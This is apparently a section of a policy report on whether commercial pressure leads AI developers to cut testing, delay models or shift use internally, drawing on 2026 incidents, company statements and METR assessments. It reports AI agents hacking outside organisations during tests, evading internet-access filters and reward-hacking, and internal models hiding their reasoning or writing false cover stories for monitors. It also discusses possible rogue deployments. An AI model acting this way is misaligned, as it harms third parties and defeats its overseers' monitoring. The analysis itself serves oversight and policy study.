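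Small updates should need less testing than new models, since a change in tone is unlikely to enable a model to design a virus. But an update that OpenAI considered too minor to announce made GPT-4o flatter users, and the company concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch.

Frequent testing can also be worse than occasional testing. Anthropic's first policy required a full set of tests every three months. In 2024, the company admitted that it had finished one set three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability. It lengthened the interval to six months, saying that this would avoid rushed work. The change may have produced better tests, although the longer interval on its own looks like a relaxation of the policy.

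Developers may also do more of their testing earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, said on X that release is no longer the important barrier, because a clever misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. OpenAI has moved toward earlier testing since the Hugging Face break-in. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before each stage, from research to internal use to release, and says that the new requirements slow the company's releases. Under such a system, it would matter less if the final tests lasted only a few days. The short tests of 2025 came before this system, so it can't excuse them.

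None of these explanations addresses the testers' complaint that their work had become less thorough as well as shorter. Similar complaints came from OpenAI's staff in 2024, its testers in 2025 and outside organisations in 2026, and the companies' answers have mostly been about efficiency. It seems likely that developers have cut some useful tests to release sooner, even allowing for the fact that testers can always use more time and that people who talk to journalists are often the unhappy ones. The record doesn't show a developer releasing a model it knew was gravely dangerous, but the pattern fits the other half of claim (c), in which a company doesn't find the danger because it hasn't looked hard enough.

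Some tests would be too slow to keep up with new models even if a company were in no hurry to release them. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn whether its models help people do dangerous biology, and found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Harder tests are also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a proper test of hacking skill would require undisclosed software flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each. A developer could therefore keep its testing period the same and still know less about each new model than about the one before.

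Outsiders may soon be able to judge the tests better. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent organisations in November 2026, and Apollo is sending a team of six to work inside the company for four months. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Thezvi thinks this falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Still, four months is much longer than the few days outside testers complained about in July.

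## Do warnings lead developers to hold models back?

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who reviewed Carlsmith's report, expects people to notice if AI systems are developing dangerous goals. He argued in 2020 that if progress is gradual, systems should fail in strange and obvious ways well before any failure is catastrophic. He thought people "presumably or hopefully won't plough ahead" with systems that kept failing like this, and that they would have time to find a solution.

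Carlsmith quotes this view but thinks it too optimistic to rely on. He calls such failures warning shots, and his examples include a system that lies to people, breaks out of a test environment or gets into other computers without permission. He agrees that warning shots should worry everyone, and he would rather see them early, while systems are weak enough to stop easily. But he doubts they will be enough, for three reasons.

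A developer may recognise a problem and still fail to fix it. Penalising a model for lying, as Cotra's imaginary company Magma does, may only teach it to avoid the lies that testers catch.

More capable systems also fail less visibly, because they are better at predicting what people will notice. In an invented example, a weak model tries to break the rules 100 times and its developer catches 80 of the attempts. A stronger model tries 60 times and the developer catches 6. Detected attempts have fallen by more than 90%, but undetected ones have risen from 20 to 54. Seeing only the fall, the developer might well conclude that the earlier model misbehaved because it was less capable.

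Finally, some developers will continue despite the warnings, because they think the risk is lower or are willing to accept more of it, and this puts pressure on more careful developers. Carlsmith can imagine a time when almost every responsible developer knows that existing systems would seek power in realistic circumstances, but people use the systems anyway.

He compares this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments were discussing it at the highest levels by the late 1960s, and scientists began to agree about it in the 1980s. The problem was still getting worse when he wrote in 2021. He admits the comparison has limits, since harm from AI could be quicker and easier to trace to whoever caused it.

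Carlsmith also gives examples that support Garfinkel's view. After several famous accidents, the United States and other countries cut back on nuclear power, perhaps too much. Fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950, and societies avoid human cloning mainly for ethical reasons. However, a country that gave up nuclear power could burn coal or gas instead, while a developer that holds back its best model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

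### Four developers get a warning

In 2021, nobody could check how AI developers would respond to a warning shot. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had each admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the incidents. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta said its Muse model had hacked another company because a testing firm's mistake gave the model internet access. Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May, guessing passwords in one case and finding login details in a public repository in the other two.

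These incidents match Carlsmith's description of a warning shot quite closely. They are weaker evidence that the models were seeking power, because the tests measured hacking skill. A model that attacks the wrong target during such a test is less worrying than one that attacks someone during an ordinary office task.

Google disclosed its incidents only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. A company that keeps a warning to itself can learn from it, but its rivals, customers and regulators can't. Garfinkel's argument depends on people generally noticing the problem, so Google's four-month silence counts against it.

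Harm can also be harder to trace than Carlsmith hoped. In September, AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website. The research lab Transluce said their tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but it could not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

### What they held back

The table lists the main cases from 2026 in which a developer delayed or limited a model.

| Developer and model | Trigger | What it held back | For how long |
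|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos | The model's hacking ability | General release, though selected organisations got a preview in April | February to June |
| OpenAI, Astra and other unreleased models | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability | Some training and internal use | Two weeks in August for most of the training, longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI, its most capable models | Agents getting round limits on their internet access | Other training, testing and use with tools | From September until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards |
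| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | A release planned for October | No date given when OpenAI stopped it |
| Meta, a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Release | Unclear |
| Anthropic, its next model | No particular incident | The start of pre-training | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Anthropic, some finished models | Weak safeguards against misuse | General release | Until the safeguards improve |

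Holding back Mythos was probably Anthropic's most expensive delay. In October, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on X that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches. He gave no dollar figure. If Mythos would have raised sales by a fifth, as in the earlier estimate, a four-month delay cost roughly $2 billion at the rate of sales in the first half of the year. Any sales to the organisations that had the preview would reduce the loss.

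Four months is also more than twice as long as the leading developer usually keeps its lead. If Anthropic really had a lead of several months, it gave up an advantage that its competitors would have valued highly.

OpenAI's pause in September was broader than the one in August. Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got around a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Neither account describes serious damage, so OpenAI seems to have responded strongly to a fairly small warning, much as Garfinkel would expect.

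The decision to stop GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a warning can lead a developer to hold a model back. KTVU reports that OpenAI halted the rollout on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given. OpenAI had planned to launch within weeks, rivals were close behind, and many customers might never have noticed the fault. Claim (c), that the cost of waiting outweighs known danger, was therefore false of OpenAI in this case. But the previous version of Astra was still on sale, so OpenAI gave up an improvement rather than its whole place in the market.

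Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, mentioned the delay to Muse while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat. People can therefore cite a delay to argue against regulation as well as for it.

Google limited access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model on 30 September, but this did not lead to a long pause in its releases. Google brought out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on a partisan website hostile to calls for AI regulation. Limiting access to a model at first and widening it later may be a sensible way to learn about the model, but it may also be an ordinary product launch.

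Developers had delayed models before any of these break-ins. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for launch, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were about to launch their own models, and he was completing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, he told the team to take the time it needed. After nearly a week of tests, the team decided that the model was less dangerous than it had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei called the delay painful, but it was shorter than most of the waits in the table. The case shows that a developer will accept a short delay for a test with a clear answer, even under commercial pressure.

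### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced the delay to its next model. News reports differ on what was delayed. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay to the model's release, while *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes a delay to its training. Eadicicco reports both a training delay and a pause in the release of new advanced models.

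Anthropic seems to have moved the start of pre-training from November to January and, separately, postponed the general release of some other models until it is better at detecting and preventing misuse. The pause in releases was probably partial, because Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* and Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* both refer to only some models or launches.

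The difference matters for the argument about deployment pressure because postponing a release loses sales immediately, while delaying pre-training loses none until the new model would have gone on sale. That may be many months later, and the company may make up some of the time before then.

Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the training delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress on safety was unsatisfactory in January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called six weeks a substantial delay because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress in six weeks as it had made in twelve weeks the previous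 year. But faster progress leaves less time between a warning and the next, more capable model, which is one of the situations Carlsmith worried about most.

Outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for most of this. The Tech Trenches post points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin. The company also decides for itself when the safety work is good enough.

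Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had recently chosen to put off pre-training a new model "for more than a month", to protect it better against theft. The Tech Trenches post, though sceptical, takes this disclosure as a sign that the delay is real, since a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal trouble.

### Did investors reward the delay?

WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57 on the day of the announcement, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45. Eadicicco puts the company's valuation at around $1.3 trillion, which would make the gain worth roughly $200 billion. The earlier estimate of the revenue lost by holding back a new model for six weeks was $1.56 billion. If the announcement caused the rise, Anthropic's caution added more than 100 times as much to its market value as the estimated loss in revenue.

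The training delay almost certainly caused only part of the rise in Anthropic's share price. Investors could have read about the delay in the prospectus a month before. The share price was also recovering from a slump. In early trading on 24 November, it had fallen below the initial offering price, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, and investors had been selling AI shares generally.

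The shares also rose because MSCI, a company that compiles stock-market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the end of that day's trading. Funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of Amodei's essay. The shares had risen about 7% in the morning, according to the Tech Trenches post, so more than half of the gain came later in the day.

The share price better supports a weaker conclusion, that investors did not see a six-week delay as a serious loss. This counts against the idea that new shareholders will punish any delay. Investors might react differently if Anthropic announced that it was withdrawing a product that already brought in billions.

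### What employees are afraid of

Six days before Amodei's announcement, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios story *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at both companies doubted whether some unreleased models could ever be safe to release. The story drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some wanted the companies to keep future frontier models for internal use, some wanted them to stop training new ones, and others thought the companies could fix the problems.

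The sources said that more capable models are better at cheating to earn rewards during reinforcement learning. They also described a problem with monitoring models' written reasoning, which developers have relied on so that people or software can spot a plan to break the rules. The most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026), which summarises the Axios story.

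If this is accurate, Carlsmith was right that warnings would become fainter as systems became more capable. The incidents that led to the summer's pauses were easy to recognise once somebody looked, because other companies' computers had records of the intrusions. A misleading explanation has no outside victim with such records. Staff did notice some of the misleading explanations, though, so the warnings have not stopped yet.

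Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some employees feared executives would put profit ahead of safety. Several also said their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. An executive who understands the danger and sells the model anyway would be the clearest case of claim (c), but one who has lost touch may sincerely believe the model is safe.

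An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. According to IBTimes UK, the story contains no response from executives to the specific charge about profit.

Two dozen anonymous sources are harder to dismiss than two, and some staff have said similar things openly. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. But anonymous employees can exaggerate, and those who are content have less reason to call a journalist. The employees' fear about profit also concerns future launches, and none of the summaries describes a manager who had already overruled a clear warning.

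The story reached politicians within hours. Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the following year to act. Carlsmith expected this kind of public alarm to change laws and markets after a serious failure, and thought it might be enough to prevent a catastrophe. Public alarm can't help much if the resulting law takes three years to pass when the next model is only three months away.

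### The launches that went ahead

In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei called for slower progress. Ten days later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

He had allowed for this by writing that pacing did not mean stopping training or technical progress. A launch also does no harm if the model is safe enough, and nothing in these reports shows that Opus 5.5 was not. But the essay had called on companies to improve their models more slowly, and it was hard to see any change in Anthropic's release schedule. The Tech Trenches post contrasts the company's delay of a training run that nobody can see with its on-time release of the models that would earn money that quarter.

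The prospectus suggests a similar limit. As mentioned earlier, the blogger thezvi reads it as saying that Anthropic will slow down in general only if the rest of the industry does. The training delay and the long wait for Mythos were exceptions, because Anthropic acted alone in both cases. The company apparently accepts a delay of weeks or months without waiting for its rivals, but it has not promised to fall far behind them.

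In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which announced the training delay, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi responds that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see. A delay that looks like a sacrifice may therefore have been unavoidable.

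### Why would a company wait?

Developers usually say that they hold models back out of concern for safety. If that is the reason, they should wait longer when the danger looks greater, accept real losses, and resume only after fixing the problem. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra fits this well, as do some of the changes at Anthropic. Business Today reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of people from training and running its models to security, alignment and monitoring, and was moving well over 100 in that direction. The company had also fixed more than 18,000 security problems. A company that only wanted to look careful would have little reason to take so many engineers away from its products.

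If companies were instead acting out of fear of lawsuits and investigations, they would hold back mainly after harming an identifiable outsider, and would be less careful with a model that had not yet hurt anyone. That fear could explain OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face break-in, which a good lawyer would have recommended, and California did later sue the company. But it is hard to explain Anthropic's decision to put off training a model this way, because no particular incident prompted it.

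A company short of computing power would delay its largest training runs and its most expensive models but still launch cheap ones. Anthropic's behaviour fits this pattern well. It was already short of chips, and it put off a large training run but launched the cheaper Opus 5.5. The company says it is using the time partly to set up more secure computing systems, which could be a safety measure, a sign that the hardware was not ready, or both. If a shortage is the real reason for the delay, training will begin when the chips are available, even if the safety work is unfinished.

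This explanation fits OpenAI less well, because a company that was only short of chips would not have added monitoring that uses so much computing power.

A company seeking good publicity would choose delays that cost it little and publicize them widely. The Tech Trenches post notes that Anthropic described its training delay as a business risk before the listing and as an example of responsible leadership afterwards. By contrast, the news about GPT-6.1 Astra came out in a newspaper report about failed safety tests, which suggests that its developer was not seeking publicity.

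A developer can want attention for a delay and still be sincere about it. Amodei openly hopes that good publicity will spread careful habits through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This would give developers a selfish reason to be careful, but only if job applicants and customers can tell real caution from a show of it. Someone who wants a job at Anthropic also has a reason to praise its safety practices, as thezvi points out, so rivals may overestimate how much applicants care.

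A company hoping for favourable regulation would ask for rules that burden its competitors more than itself. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, accuses Amodei of doing this. He argues that only rich developers could afford the necessary lawyers, so they would end up writing the rules and keeping newcomers out. He also complains that Amodei does not consider who would control the regulators.

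However, Amodei is asking for stricter rules than Anthropic follows. He wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, while Anthropic's own trial rule requires 14 days. In passages that thezvi quotes, he also opposes a federal law that would stop most states from passing tougher laws, and says that obeying safety rules should not protect a company from being sued. A developer that wanted lighter regulation would have asked for the opposite on both points. Rules of this kind could still help Anthropic if they slowed its rivals more than they slowed Anthropic.

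OpenAI's decisions in September seem to be the best evidence that safety concerns can stop a launch, because other explanations fit them less well. Anthropic's decisions in November are more ambiguous, because safety concerns, a desire for publicity or a shortage of chips could each have led the company to delay training and then make an announcement. Anthropic's actions in January should help distinguish these explanations, especially if the computing power is ready and the safety work is not.

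### Asking everyone to slow down

Leaders of AI companies increasingly say they want limits that apply to every company. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for "common limits" across the industry. Developers would go beyond a limit only if they understood their models' behavior well enough. The essay also gave figures on OpenAI's progress in pre-training, which could help other companies judge whether OpenAI was keeping to an agreement. Sam Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while and said he hoped the field could agree on such limits.

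Amodei would rather have Congress pass a law that requires risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators who work inside each company, and that limits how fast companies can use AI to build better AI. The law would also let regulators block the training or deployment of a model whose abilities had passed a threshold without a matching improvement in safety. He writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

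Both proposals imply that warnings have done more to persuade these leaders of the danger than to change what they will do alone. Carlsmith predicted roughly this when he wrote that careful developers might understand the problem and still feel pressure from careless ones. This also fits the models of competition described earlier, in which a company would gladly slow down if a rule made its rivals do the same. The delays of 2026 show that developers have some freedom to wait without such a rule, but the longest delay of known length lasted about four months.

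Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian countries might build powerful AI first, but also because AI could do so much good and because he believes that companies can build it safely. He says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. In reply, thezvi asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. If he would, competition is what keeps Anthropic going, and a verifiable agreement might stop it. If he would want to continue even then, what matters most is whether he is right that Anthropic would recognise a warning serious enough to change his mind.

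## Does the pressure also apply to use inside the company?

The pressure to deploy early also applies inside the company, because a developer can benefit from a model the day training ends if its own researchers use it to build the next one. Internal use requires no customers, outside reviewers or launch date, and most rules on frontier AI take effect only at release. A model may therefore already be in heavy use inside the company while the public has no access to it.

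### Why keep the best model at home?

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the testing company Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect developers to use their most advanced systems internally first and never release some of them.

A company might keep its best model for internal use because AI researchers are scarce and expensive. A model that could do their job might take the company from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, which could be worth far more than the income from selling access. Keeping the model secret also prevents rivals from buying it and using it to speed up their own research. Launching first would therefore help rivals, whereas in the models of competition described earlier it gave the company an advantage.

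Stix and colleagues had only a few examples when they wrote. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, and it finished Voice Engine, a system that imitates voices, more than a year before making it public. Stix and colleagues praise OpenAI's caution over Voice Engine, but delaying a release for customers' safety can also give the developer a head start in using the system.

The prediction that companies would cut back on releases has not really come true so far. Anthropic launched several models in the autumn of 2026, and it had little choice because it needed revenue to pay its computing bills. But in the first half of that year, it spent more than twice as much on computing for training, research and its own use of Claude as on computing to serve customers.

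### Are the checks weaker indoors?

Stix and colleagues think the pressure also applies to internal use. A company has to make a product safe enough to sell, but its own staff will tolerate a less safe model. Researchers often work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request and would never be sold. Safeguards can also make a model less capable, which tempts a company to loosen them for its own use. And a model that helps with research may need access to the company's code, its computing clusters and perhaps the systems that train and monitor its successors. More access makes the model more useful but harder to oversee. Stix and colleagues admit that much of this is informed guesswork, because developers disclose little about internal use.

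For ordinary faults, a developer may well have more reason to be cautious about internal use than about release to customers. The developer bears all of the loss if a coding agent wipes the developer's own research, but only part of it if the agent wipes a customer's database. Expert staff may also spot such faults sooner than customers would.

Stix and colleagues' argument is much stronger for "scheming", which means secretly pursuing goals the designers did not intend. A scheming model could do excellent work while passing its goals on to the next model. According to CBS News, Anthropic similarly warned investors in its prospectus that flaws passed from one model to another could be "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them.

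METR has looked at the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing.

### How much does AI speed up AI research?

Anthropic said in September that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led.

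The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

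The main measurement behind this is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the result depends on how METR did the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4.

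METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On the simplest reading, without AI's contribution Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Employees using the most capable internal model gave a far higher figure, saying it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence. Still, a twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a doubling for the company. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and the other 45%, such as waiting for experiments to finish, takes as long as before, the whole job goes about twice as fast.

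It's less clear that the speed-up will last. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that anyone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. It also reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's estimate.

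The acceleration is easier to see when the unreleased models are included. METR's data cover three that finished training between July and October, and The Indian Express attributes the speed-up to the company's unreleased models. This is direct evidence that a company can use a model it withholds from customers.

thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. That is a lot to rest on a few months of ratings by Anthropic's own models. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop progress within a year, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work and it isn't confident about them. Its interviewees said that AI mostly assists researchers and does not yet make the most important contributions on its own.

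Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing it would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The explanation is reasonable, and it also shows how valuable Anthropic thinks the speed-up would be to a competitor.

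### Who decides when the speed-up is dangerous?

In Anthropic's safety framework, the commitments to delay now apply only to models that could fit about two years of earlier progress into one, so the company has some reason to prefer an estimate that puts the speedup just under twofold.

Anthropic said in its public August risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was a speedup of just under 2x. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called a speedup above 2x plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one of the indicators in the private version.

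METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the story about Magma and now works at METR, went further after reading the assessment and said it looked as if Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

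None of this shows that Anthropic hid a danger. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. But customers can refuse to buy a product they doubt, while nobody outside the company could have challenged this judgement without seeing the private figures.

### What would a wait indoors cost?

The blogger thezvi says the core of the business plan in Anthropic's prospectus is using AI to build better AI. A developer that fell behind its rivals because it never used AI this way would lose a great deal, but one that tested a model for another few weeks before using it internally would lose much less.

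Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's existing models make its researchers 1.5 times as fast as they would be unaided, and a new model would make them twice as fast as unaided. If the company keeps the new model from them for six weeks, they do nine weeks' worth of unaided work instead of twelve. They could make up those three weeks' worth of work in a week and a half at the new speed, so the next model arrives that much later.

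If a new model adds a fifth to Anthropic's sales, as assumed earlier, that lateness would cost the company about $0.4 billion in revenue. Keeping a finished model from customers for the same six weeks would cost $1.56 billion. So claim (b), that waiting costs the developer something, also holds for use inside the company. The sum is smaller than one might expect, although later models would be late too unless the company caught up.

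The delay caused by waiting grows as AI does more of the research. If existing models double the speed of research and the new one would make it ten times as fast, a six-week wait delays the next model by nearly five weeks. A company that expects such a jump, and thinks whoever makes it first will stay ahead, has a strong reason to skip tests. Claim (c), that the disadvantages of waiting outweigh known danger, is therefore more likely to be true of internal use later than it is now.

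### A break-in during a test

An AI system can affect the outside world without anyone deciding to deploy it, which Carlsmith calls "unintentional deployment". Between 11 and 13 July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find that the agents were probably its own until 20 July, when it moved to contain them. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them.

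According to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), the incident and AI's growing role in building AI led Amodei to call for slower progress in September.

The harm occurred before OpenAI had any test results to inform a release decision. Delaying the launch another six months would not have protected Hugging Face, which was not a customer for these agents and had not agreed to any risk. Hugging Face also knew about the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. OpenAI would have needed to run checks before the test and monitor the agents during it.

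The break-in is weak evidence about commercial pressure. California blames haste in its lawsuit against OpenAI, but a patient company could make the same mistake, and more testing creates more opportunities to make it. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. At that rate, ten times as many runs would lead to about thirty hacked organisations.

### Fourteen days

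On 30 November, Anthropic announced a limit on its own use of new models, along with its delay to pre-training. Whenever it finishes training a model more capable than its predecessors, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research meant to make future models more capable. According to *Anthropic pone un límite al uso de IA*, staff may use the model for safety tests and alignment work during the wait, once the company judges it safe for internal use.

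Amodei calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen the wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that he thinks models can't yet build their successors without people but could "in the near future". He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for any model that is a significant advance, with narrow exceptions for safety work. An authority could extend the wait.

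Without a required wait before internal use, each day of testing keeps researchers on an older model for another day. If the company must wait two weeks, testing during that time causes no extra delay, because the researchers could not have used the new model anyway. The rule removes one reason to skip tests, though it doesn't force anyone to run good ones. A law would do the same for every developer it covered, so a careful company would not fall behind a careless one during the wait.

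The wait also has more effect when progress is faster. Suppose each model builds its successor in half the time the previous one took, so five generations take 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 weeks. The table adds a wait before each model may start.

| Wait | First generation | Fifth generation | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 weeks | 1 week | 31 weeks |
| 14 days | 18 weeks | 3 weeks | 41 weeks |
| 60 days | 25 weeks | 10 weeks | 74 weeks |
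| 90 days | 29 weeks | 14 weeks | 95 weeks |

A fourteen-day delay barely lengthens the first generation but triples the length of the fifth. At the current pace the rule slows Anthropic very little, so it is easy to adopt and a poor test of the company's willingness to sacrifice anything. The effective delay would also be somewhat shorter than these figures, because older models could keep working on the successor during the fourteen days.

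Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic keeps the rule, a complaint made in the Tech Trenches post. The company also decides for itself what counts as safety work, which often overlaps with work on capabilities. For example, software that finds errors in training data could make the next model both safer and more capable. A developer might also use an unfinished version of a model before the legal waiting period starts, or split one large advance into several small ones to avoid it.

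Anthropic has accepted longer delays to internal use than its rule requires. The Straits Times reports that the company has postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, but the report doesn't give the length of the delay. In a passage that Scripps News quotes, Amodei calls the setbacks to internal and commercial launches "costly delays".

### Do release rules push the danger indoors?

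*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that legal duties begin mainly when a developer releases a system, and that developers must disclose very little about internal use. California's SB 53 is a partial exception. It requires large developers to cover internal use in their safety frameworks and to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from that use.

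Other laws may cover internal use even if they don't seem to. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 laws and proposals in the United States and the European Union, and found that regulators could usually read "deploy" to include internal use. Some definitions include it explicitly, but nobody knows how courts would read the rest.

A developer would want to use a new model internally even without a rule that delays its release, but such a rule can lengthen the time when only the developer has the model. It can also free computing power. A company that is short of chips and has to wait three months to sell a new model can use the chips that would have served customers for research instead, and so reach the next model sooner.

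Whether this makes people less safe depends on the danger. Keeping a model inside the company is a sensible response to weak safeguards against misuse, because criminals can't misuse a model they can't access. It offers much less protection against a model that might seek power, particularly if the model is helping to build its successor, as in *AI 2027*. Yudkowsky and Soares think that building a superintelligence is enough to cause disaster, so on their view keeping it inside the company would hardly help. Secrecy also removes the public scrutiny that often makes companies fix a problem.

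There is no good evidence yet that laws have led companies to use models internally instead of releasing them. The long delays of 2026 were mostly voluntary, and developers usually gave misuse or security as a reason. Those reasons apply less to a company's own researchers, so a company can keep using a model internally during a delay that looks like complete restraint from outside. OpenAI's pauses, by contrast, also restricted its own work.

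Stix and colleagues recommend testing for scheming before internal use, limiting which staff can use the most capable models, and giving selected officials information about those models. Amodei likewise wants the law to require risk assessments for models that companies use only internally, according to Scripps News. If the same checks were required before internal use and before release, a developer would gain nothing by keeping an untested model to itself. A rule about internal use would be harder to enforce than one about release, because outsiders can see a product launch but not which model a company's researchers are using.
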